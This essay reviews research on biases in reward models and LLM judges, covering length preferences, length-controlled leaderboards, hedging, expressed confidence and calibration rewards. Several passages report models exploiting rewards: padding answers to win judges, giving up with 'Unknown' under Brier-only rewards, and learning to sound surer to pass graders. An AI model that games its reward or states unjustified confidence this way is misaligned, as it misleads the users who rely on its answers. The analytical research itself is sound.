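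PRISM provides little evidence about length preferences because Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce participants' effort and partly to keep length from influencing their ratings. Even within this limit, longer answers scored somewhat higher, as did answers with numbered points or a question at the end. Answers with line breaks, refusals or phrases such as "As an AI" scored lower. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. Style has little room to vary in such short answers, so this figure can't show how people would judge longer answers with more formatting.

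### What changes along with the population

The datasets differ in how judgments were collected as well as in who made them. Reddit votes come from forum members who chose to read a thread, where the competing comments appeared publicly alongside many others. HH-RLHF labels come from paid annotators comparing two model answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that this dataset had 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels. Annotators for Community Alignment were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. If jokes do well on Reddit and badly in HH-RLHF, the cause could be the people, the prompts, the instructions or the quality of the jokes.

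None of the three studies offers much evidence about length. PRISM capped it, the five-country survey used answers of two or three sentences, and Movva and colleagues held it constant to study other features. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness might dominate the choices. This excluded the questions on which researchers can most easily check whether an answer's confidence is justified.

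Language also limits comparisons between countries. PRISM's participants all used English. Community Alignment covers five languages, but its annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, and many had been to university. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about people in Brazil or India who speak no English, who may have different expectations of how a polite or authoritative answer sounds.

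A direct test would rewrite the same answers in different styles and show the versions to readers in several countries under the same instructions. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 come close. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected more than 2,100 preference comparisons in 14 languages, but the texts were morals drawn from stories. Participants cared more about whether a moral suited the story than about the moral's cultural origin. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examined the style of interpersonal advice that models gave in 12 languages other than English. It used AI judges to measure how the advice was written, so it doesn't show what readers in those languages would prefer.

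The closest evidence comes from Movva and colleagues' analysis of Community Alignment, which tested which preferences varied with annotators' backgrounds. The clearest difference between countries concerned style, namely whether a drafted text should be plain prose or follow an outline or letter template. The preference for paragraphs over lists varied with age, education and gender. The published results show that these differences are statistically significant, but not which groups prefer what. Movva and colleagues also removed all non-English prompts, and annotators in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their own languages, so the comparison is probably mostly between the United States and India.

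## Length as padding and as needed detail

Much of the suspicion of long answers goes back to *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training comes with longer output. They trained language models in three settings: general questions with labels from people (WebGPT), technical questions with labels from upvotes (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated labels (RLCD). Answers grew longer in all three, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT. They then grouped the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Those rises accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came with the shift to longer answers.

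They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward at a fixed target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. On WebGPT, a panel of language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests that judges do not simply count words. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer (141 tokens) than those from the length-trained model (118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, ruled out repetitive text and so led the length-trained model to write more descriptively. If they are right, the reward for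 length improved the answers indirectly.

The reward models exaggerated the preference for length in the data. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched between 56% and 63% of the labels, yet the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt ran from 0.55 to 0.72. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, training produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. The judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same balancing produced a reward model barely better than guessing (52.6%).

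Singhal and colleagues allowed that length may be legitimate to optimise, because longer answers can be more informative. Later papers have tended to cite the work as evidence of a defect. Huang and colleagues take the length-only experiment as a sign that reward models may be strongly biased, and Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, cite the paper for the claim that length bias distorts users' experience. The original measurements don't show which view is right, because the method attributes an improvement to length even when an answer moves into a longer band by covering a point it used to miss.

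### What a word count leaves out

An invented example separates five quantities that people run together when they call an answer "long". Someone needs to know ten things, and a 100-word answer covers five of them. Here are three ways of doubling its length:

| Version | Words | Repeated words | Distinct points per 100 words | Needed points covered | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 25 s |
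| Same text twice | 200 | 100 | 2.5 | 5 of 10 | 50 s |
| Five irrelevant points added | 200 | 0 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 50 s |
| Five needed points added | 200 | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 50 s |

A program can count words, detect repetition, estimate reading time (here at 240 words a minute) and, with more effort, estimate how much information each word carries. But the last two versions are identical on all of these measures. They differ only in coverage, which a designer can't measure without knowing what the asker needed.

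### One question, three askers

Suppose three people ask how to jump-start a car: a novice with a free afternoon, a mechanic who has forgotten which clamp goes on last, and another novice who is standing at the roadside, late for a train. A 30-word answer gives the order of the four clamps. A 120-word answer adds which engine to start first and why the last clamp goes on bare metal. A 400-word answer also explains how to tell the terminals apart and what to do if the engine still won't start.

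Take the value of an answer to be the usefulness of what it tells the asker, minus the cost of reading it. The numbers below are invented:

| Asker | Usefulness of the 30-, 120- and 400-word answers | Reading cost per 100 words | Value of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with time | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5 | 0.85, 2.4, **4.0** |
| Mechanic | 2, 2.2, 2.3 | 0.5 | **1.85**, 1.6, 0.3 |
| Novice in a hurry | 1, 3, 6 | 2 | 0.4, **0.6**, −2.0 |

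The best length is different for each of them. The long answer suits neither the mechanic, who already knows most of it, nor the hurried novice at the roadside, who could use all of it but has no time to read it. Differences like these may explain some of the disagreement over verbosity among annotators, who usually have to guess who is asking.

A length penalty assumes that all users mind extra reading equally. The common rate of 0.001 points per character deducts about 0.6 points per 100 words. This can be a sensible correction even if longer answers really are more informative, because an annotator who is paid to read both answers doesn't mind the extra reading as much as a user in a hurry does. But the justification then depends on how much users mind reading, which a designer could measure, and doesn't require length to be superficial.

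*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length of a response is ill-defined for many queries and proposes stating it in the prompt. This works for people who know how much they want to read, but novices may not know how much there is to learn, which makes it hard for them to choose a length.

### Length as a route to quality

Extra words can affect the score of an answer in three ways:

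- extra words → more needed points covered → better answer → higher score
- extra words → more to read → worse answer → lower score
- extra words → appearance of thoroughness → higher score

The first two chains pass through the quality of the answer, and the last bypasses it. In the notation used earlier for bullet points, the first two make up q, the real improvement, and the last is b, the part that misleads. In the first chain, length is a cause of quality, so asking whether annotators chose an answer for its length or for its quality assumes that this chain is missing.

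One common correction regresses scores on word count and subtracts the estimated effect, which combines the effects of all three chains. Another trains the reward model on tied pairs, made by padding an answer with filler. This is more selective, because filler covers no new points and so leaves the first chain alone. But a tie also trains the reward model to treat filler as harmless, and if reading takes time, the shorter version should score higher.

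Kim and colleagues come close to this design. They sampled about 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won, and had a language model lengthen or shorten answers by adding or cutting filler and redundant sentences while keeping the meaning. They checked whether a reference reward model still ranked each pair the same way. In 47% of pairs, most of the rewrites reversed the ranking. They used these reversals to train new reward models, and added pairs of equal length in which one answer had lost detail or accuracy so that the new models would still learn to reward content.

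A language model trained with the best of these reward models wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the ordinary version. Before any adjustment for length, an automatic judge preferred its answers to a fixed opponent's 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the other model's, so much of the missing text was probably padding. The evidence about the reward model itself is weaker. On pairs from a public leaderboard in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. It no longer favoured long answers, but it still could not predict when people would prefer a short one.

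Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean separation between content and length. In their diagnostic rules, they also treat it as "implausible" for a model to prefer the shorter of two answers with equally good content, but that preference would be reasonable for the traveller who is running late.

### Desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a decomposition that many later papers on length bias draw on. They propose that the quality an annotator sees in an answer z to a prompt x has two parts:

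Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

D is "desirability", the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity, not on length. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer given the prompt. It is measured as conditional entropy and grows with length.

The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, here also GPT-4. Answers pasted three times won fewer than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When the researchers asked for detailed or concise answers, the detailed ones beat the ordinary ones and the concise ones lost to them. So the judge favored extra words when they added information, but marked down crude padding.

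Human judges preferred the detailed answer to the ordinary one 62% of the time, and the concise answer to the ordinary one only 11% of the time. Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten public reward models, and all ten ranked detailed above ordinary and ordinary above concise. They present this as length bias, but the ranking alone can't show that, since people ranked the answers the same way. Showing bias would require evidence that the models' preference was stronger than people's, or that it persisted where the detail was useless.

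One AlpacaEval instruction asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one because the question didn't need a long answer.

The decomposition explains why length and preference correlate, but it can't determine how long an answer should be. Irrelevant facts raise entropy as well as needed ones, so Hu and colleagues have to count irrelevance as a loss of desirability. The formula also contains nothing about the asker, so the 400-word answer about the car has the same information mass for the mechanic as for the novice.

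### Corrections that go too far

Huang and colleagues found that the fixed penalty per character often turns a reward model's preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. As a result, the average absolute correlation between length and score across 33 reward models fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, while their own regression reduced it to 0.02. When they trained the language model Gemma-2-9B with the penalised rewards, its answers became shorter than before training. For cases in which longer answers are better, they provide a constant for subtracting only part of the estimated bias, but a designer still has to decide how much to subtract.

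Fein and colleagues looked for overcorrection with school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem they had a language model produce a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They then recorded how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

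| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Verbose wins after their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, and it seemed to do well on verbose solutions only because it favoured long ones. The developers of the other four had curated the training data to remove any preference for verbosity, and these models often score a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Making a correct solution longer lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

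To correct this, Fein and colleagues find and remove the direction in the model's hidden representation that separates verbose from concise correct solutions. This narrows the gap for all five models and hardly changes accuracy on concise solutions, except for a small drop in DeBERTa.

They want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed, so that verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer win, and they state that their target is "not global length neutrality". A verbose rewrite of a correct solution might deserve a somewhat lower score than a concise version, since it takes nearly three times as long to read. But on almost any view it shouldn't score below a wrong answer, so the overcorrection is a real fault.

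Fein and colleagues' results on the mixed tasks of RewardBench 2 show why neutrality towards length would be a poor target. The four models that penalised verbose mathematics still tended to score longer answers higher on these tasks, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction that helped with mathematics raised this correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A designer aiming for neutrality across the benchmark would have lowered the correlation instead and made the model worse at mathematics. Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where most of the disagreement about length lies.

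### Length control on public leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank language models by preference face the same problem. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model could gain by writing more. When they told GPT-4 to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. They therefore fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

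P(model preferred to baseline) = sigmoid(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the estimated effect of length. Because tanh flattens out, each additional word matters less. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the length-controlled win rate, which narrows GPT-4's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

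Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that a model affects the judge partly through the length of its answers and that this part should not count. They explicitly assume that the user wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. Like the regression of Huang and colleagues, their adjustment removes credit for needed detail along with credit for padding.

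Hu and colleagues compared the corrected figures with human votes. Each row gives the win rate of answers that GPT-4 wrote under a special instruction, against its ordinary answers:

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

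In every row, the correction moved the judge's results further from people's votes. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable, and they propose comparing each answer with a reference of similar length instead. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Dubois and colleagues, who were estimating what the judge would choose at equal length, whereas people were voting on the answers as written. But the bottom row still shows the problem with the assumption, because people clearly preferred the fuller answers and the corrected figure makes them no better than the ordinary ones.

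The best argument for the correction is that it made AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models more like that of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's ranking used visitors' unadjusted votes, so the result suggests that the GPT-4 judge favoured long-winded models more than people did. Both findings can be true, because some developers may have tuned their models to score well with the judge by padding, while a single model told to be detailed mostly adds information.

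The regression can also score a bad answer as if it were merely short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, which left a raw win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the length control raised this to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting how much the length term can explain brought the figure down to 12.2%. Length control also left some incentive to adjust length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

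Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment for human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added answer length and counts of formatting elements to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models. The ranking changed, and they concluded that style has a strong effect on the votes. Human preference can't be the standard for this adjustment, as it can for a correction to an automatic judge, because the adjustment is to human preference itself.

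It also assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect on every vote. Suppose a model that writes long answers beats a model that writes shorter ones 62% of the time, a lead of 0.49 in the regression. If the regression attributes 0.41 of that lead to length, based on all the votes, the adjusted lead is 0.08 and the predicted win rate is 52%. The result is the same whether the extra words were padding or the reason people found the answers useful. The analysis is observational, and length might be correlated with quality. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, acknowledged the same limitations for positive tone when it later extended the method to the sentiment of answers.

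Li and colleagues present the adjustment as a way to separate the effects of style and content. A leaderboard can publish both rankings, but a reward model has to return a single score. Other leaderboards have adopted the adjustment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Loading time doesn't affect the quality of the text, but it would still matter to the driver at the roadside.

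## Hedging and expressed confidence

A length penalty also discourages phrases like "probably" and "unless you have kidney disease", which add words but no new claim. This may be one reason the length penalties that Lamparth and colleagues tried made answers overconfident as well as shorter. Designers also target hedging directly, along with its opposite, expressed confidence. Some hedges are padding, but others change what an answer means.

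### Four kinds of hedge

Suppose someone who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen for a headache. The two drugs together raise the risk of stomach bleeding, and the risk is greater for some people than for others. The answer could hedge in four ways:

| Kind of hedge | Example | What the user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports uncertainty | "Studies disagree about how much the combination raises the risk." | A reason not to rely on any single figure |
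| States a condition | "The risk is higher if you have had a stomach ulcer or take a blood thinner." | A warning that changes the answer for some people |
| Is a courtesy | "You might perhaps like to read the leaflet." | A softer tone |
| Protects the speaker | "I'm an AI and can't give medical advice." | Very little, if every answer carries the same line |

The condition is the easiest to defend, and no confidence score can replace it. If 5% of the people who ask have had an ulcer and the combination is safe for everyone else, "this is safe, with 95% confidence" would be calibrated across the whole group, but it would mislead anyone who has had an ulcer, because they need to know which group they are in.

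The standard disclaimer is the hardest kind of hedge to defend, and annotators have some reason to mark it down. A line that appears under every medical answer can't help users tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one, and its main beneficiary is probably the company that might be sued.

One sentence can serve several of these purposes. "You may want to check with your pharmacist" could be a courtesy, a disclaimer, or the best advice in the answer, since a pharmacist can look up everything else the person takes. A program that counts words such as "may" and "might" can't distinguish these uses. Liu and colleagues trained BiasReducer to recognise hedging from an automatic text measurement alone, so a correction based on it could affect all four kinds of hedging.

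### Why confidence is part of the answer

"This will cause bleeding" and "this may cause bleeding" are different claims, and the second can be true when the first is false. Weather forecasters have long had a way of scoring such differences, called the Brier score. If an answer states a probability q, the penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. For a claim that is 60% likely to be true, the expected penalties are:

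- stating 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- stating 95%: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36

Under the Brier score, stating a probability of q when the true probability is p gives an average penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the claim is, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models are calibrated, uses the Brier score for this reason.

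A reward that ignores expressed confidence gives an answer the same score whether it is stated with 60% or 95% confidence, so the model has no incentive to be calibrated or to sound more certain. Its confidence would stay roughly where it started, or shift with whatever else the reward favours. Ignoring confidence is therefore better than rewarding certainty, but worse than rewarding calibration.

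People use expressed confidence when it is informative. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had participants play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI agent answered each question, and players either relied on the answer or said they would look it up. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. In one version, the agent sounded sure whenever it was right and unsure whenever it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time.

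In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated after that. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. When the five early mistakes were hedged right answers instead, players recovered fully, reaching 98%. These results suggest that confident wrong answers do more lasting damage than hedged right ones. However, each version had only 25 participants, all based in the United States, and no real chatbot's hedges match its errors this closely.

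Zhou and colleagues also found that players relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is…", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain it's…". So when a designer makes a counterfactual pair by deleting "I'm not sure, but" from an answer, readers take the edited version as confident, even if the designer considers it neutral. Labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to treat doubt and certainty as equivalent.

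### What annotators and reward models prefer

Much of the concern about confidence in preference data goes back to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction asked the model to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it didn't know the topic, and another asked it to be authoritative and persuasive. Separate groups of paid annotators rated the answers' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive they sounded.

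Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show a bias, and Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertive answers were better or good answers simply sounded more assertive. But when they checked a subset of the answers themselves, they found that annotators had missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. Annotators even thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, when by the researchers' count they contained fewer. This is direct evidence that assertiveness misled annotators, as distinct from improving the answers.

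The cautious answers were poor examples of hedging, however, because the instruction asked the model to express doubt about everything, whether or not it knew the subject. The share of refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the error comparison, but a reader could reasonably dislike the remaining answers too. The study shows that a confident tone hides mistakes, but it offers little evidence about how people judge hedging that is used only where doubt is warranted.

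Zhou and colleagues later gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening phrase. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The phrases stopped before naming a capital, so these scores may not apply to complete answers. In the human preference data used to train that model, hedges were slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%), but so were expressions of certainty (2.95% against 2.72%). Annotators seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty. Movva and colleagues later found that annotators in several datasets marked down uncertain answers, which is consistent with this, though there too the answers may have been evasive.

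In a cleaner test, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*) took answers from RewardBench and attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same text. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, even when the benchmark marks the answer as worse. Since both versions contained the same answer, neither its accuracy nor its style can explain the difference in reward.

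Fein and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 on five reward models, using questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", and argued that a good reward model should rank the four possible answers as follows:

right ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

All five models preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, the reverse of the intended order. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy in telling the two answers apart fell by an average of 22.6%.

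Under this target, a hedge should lower a right answer's score and raise a wrong one's, so the reward model shouldn't be invariant to hedging. If the hedge lowers a right answer's score by c points and raises a wrong one's by g points, a language model gains on average by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below g/(c + g). That threshold is 50% when c and g are equal and 80% when g is four times c. The ranking doesn't set the ratio of g to c, so the designer has to choose it.

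To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the hidden representation that separates hedged from direct answers. Preference for hedging rose overall, but each reward model scored the direct version higher where it had already ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models therefore had some information about which answers were right, which their bias against hedging had obscured.

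A second experiment shows what can go wrong. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label that a reward model preferred tracked whether the model had picked the right answer. They then removed the preference for particular labels, either by half or entirely:

| Reward model | Correlation before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
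| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, which started out best calibrated. In the Llama models, the preference for a confident label was partly a bias and partly a sensible response to good answers, and the edit removed both.

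### When nobody can check the answer

The case for rewarding calibration assumes that someone can check whether a claim is true. A reward model often can't, for example when it scores an answer about sertraline. If it gives right and wrong answers the same bonus for confidence, the language model will learn to sound sure of everything. A bonus for hedging would teach it to express doubt even about simple arithmetic. The best argument I know for putting confidence on the list of features to ignore is that neither bonus produces calibration when the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

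*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) holds that when a language model judges whether an answer is correct, its verdict ideally shouldn't change if someone adds "I'm not sure" or "I'm confident" to the answer. Most of the models tested did badly by that standard, although larger ones were generally less affected. Even with a reference answer, a small Llama model accepted 95% of correct GPT-4 answers in their plain form but only 48% once they were hedged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 93% to 74%. Human judges, who also had the reference answers, were right 87.3% of the time on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

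The standard is right for that task, since an examiner with the answer key should mark "I think it's Canberra" as correct. The researchers also added the phrases without regard to whether the answers were right, so a judge lost no information by ignoring them. But for a user without an answer key, the hedge may be the only clue to how reliable the answer is.

How well hedging indicates accuracy depends on the model. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models' hedging words don't track their accuracy consistently from one set of questions to another. A judge would be unwise to trust such hedges, but their unreliability is also a reason to train models to hedge better, which a reward that ignores hedging cannot do.

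Most reward models have partial information about whether a claim is true. Suppose a reward model puts the chance that a claim is true at 70%, and a designer has it use that estimate to compute a Brier score for the language model's stated confidence. The language model then gets the highest reward by stating 70%, even if its own better-informed estimate is 90%. Learning to report the reward model's estimate is a different goal from honesty, though it may still be an improvement if the reward model is well informed.

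### Rewarding confidence and correctness together

On questions with known answers, designers can avoid these problems by checking the answer directly. Such training usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance.

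Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and trained it on

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, can expect p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and then to be honest about its chances. For the claim that is 60% likely, honesty earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.24.

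They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of right answers, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar material is still too large to rely on the model's confidence about drug interactions, for example.

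The two terms must be balanced carefully, because the Brier score alone would reward deliberate failure. An answer that the model knows to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, incurs no penalty. A guesser who states accurate confidence can also incur a lower penalty than someone who knows more. The baseline in *ConfidenceBench*, a random guess among four options with a stated confidence of 25%, has an expected penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.24 for someone who is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence.

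Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. With the Brier score alone, a small model's accuracy fell almost to zero. When they kept the point for correctness but doubled the weight of the Brier penalty, the expected reward for honesty became p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the model's chance of being right, is below one half. On one set of questions, accuracy was 9.6% on the hard ones and 53.0% on the easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% after training on correctness alone. The model had learned to give up selectively, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of zero. A user might well prefer "Unknown" to a bad guess, and Tan and colleagues leave open which a model should give when it lacks the information to answer.

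Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards avoid the problem, building on a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2026. In the quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering has a positive expected score. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Someone who is 60% sure should then decline, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward that encourages both honesty and effort is a weighted mixture of such quizzes, apart from a constant for right answers and another for wrong ones. Someone must choose the weights, which means deciding how much a confident mistake matters.

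Three of their rewards illustrate the choice. All pay 1 point for a right answer with full confidence and 0 for a wrong one with none, and all pay most for honesty. They differ in what they deduct for misstating the 60% claim:

| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient towards overconfidence | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
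| Strict towards overconfidence | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Models trained on the more lenient rewards were generally more overconfident. The strict reward seems the natural choice for medical questions, where a confident mistake can put someone in hospital, and the trivia game also favours it. But it can reduce accuracy. On the easy problems in one mathematics set, accuracy was 33% with the strict reward and 53% with a reward for correctness alone.

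All of these rewards calibrate the model to the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. If a grader accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, a claim that is 60% likely to be true will pass 72% of the time, and the model will learn to state 72% confidence. Tan and colleagues name noisy grading as a limitation. Human graders like those in the 2023 study would make the problem worse. They missed more errors when an answer sounded sure, so a model could raise its pass rate by sounding surer.

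Leng and colleagues offer a way to train without known answers, in which preference takes the place of correctness. They fine-tune the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that won a comparison and low confidence on answers that lost. In a second version, they leave the reward model alone and add

2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

to each answer's score, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores half a point above average gains 0.4 by stating 90% and loses 0.3 by stating 20%. Both versions reduced calibration error compared with ordinary training. But the second formula is linear in confidence, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average earns the most by claiming to be certain. It rewards a model for knowing which of its answers are good, but not for saying "60%" when it means 60%. Both versions also inherit whatever preference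 for a confident tone helped to decide which answers won.

Most people don't want a percentage after every sentence, but words are harder to score than numbers. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to train models to state their confidence in their output, but this method needs a number for each expression of confidence. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that models largely agree on the order of phrases such as "almost certain" and "very likely", but attach different probabilities to them. Suppose a sentence says "probably" about a claim that has a 60% chance of being true. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.24 if a reader takes "probably" to mean 60%, and 0.28 if a reader takes it to mean 80%.

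### If a reward ignores both

Current feature lists often treat confidence as superficial, and the list in BiasReducer includes hedging as well. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind JudgeBiasBench, classifies "assertiveness bias" as a bias towards superficial quality and defines it as favouring answers stated with strong confidence over hedged ones. In the paper's example, one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other begins with "Undoubtedly" and states the reverse. A judge that ignored confidence would choose the correct answer, but so would one that penalised unjustified confidence, so the example can't show which judge is better.

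A reward model that ignores both features can still reward true claims, relevance and perhaps the warning about ulcers, if the correction doesn't treat the warning as a hedge. It can no longer reward a match between how sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right.

Whether the match is lost depends on what "ignore" means. As in the earlier example of poems and recipes, a correction aimed at overall differences can miss effects that cancel out, but here that can be an advantage. Suppose hedging lowers the scores of right answers as much as it raises the scores of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. A designer who removes only the average preference for confidence then leaves this useful pattern in place, as the first edit by Fein and colleagues seems to have done. A designer who labels every hedged answer a tie with its blunt counterpart would train the pattern away,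 and the language model would get the same reward for writing "this may cause bleeding" as for "this will cause bleeding".

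## Politeness and tone across cultures

Researchers who train reward models often treat politeness as something a reward can ignore, and the papers on Crome and SteerRM both list it as superficial. A courteous hedge such as "You might perhaps like to read the leaflet" gives the same advice as a plainer version. Linguists would agree, but in their view the wording also shows the speaker's relationship to the listener.

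### Face and imposition

The most influential theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It starts from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Ordinary conversation threatens both. A request interferes with the listener's freedom and a correction withholds approval, so speakers soften them. How much softening they need depends on the weight of the threat:

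weight = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + how large an imposition the culture considers the act to be

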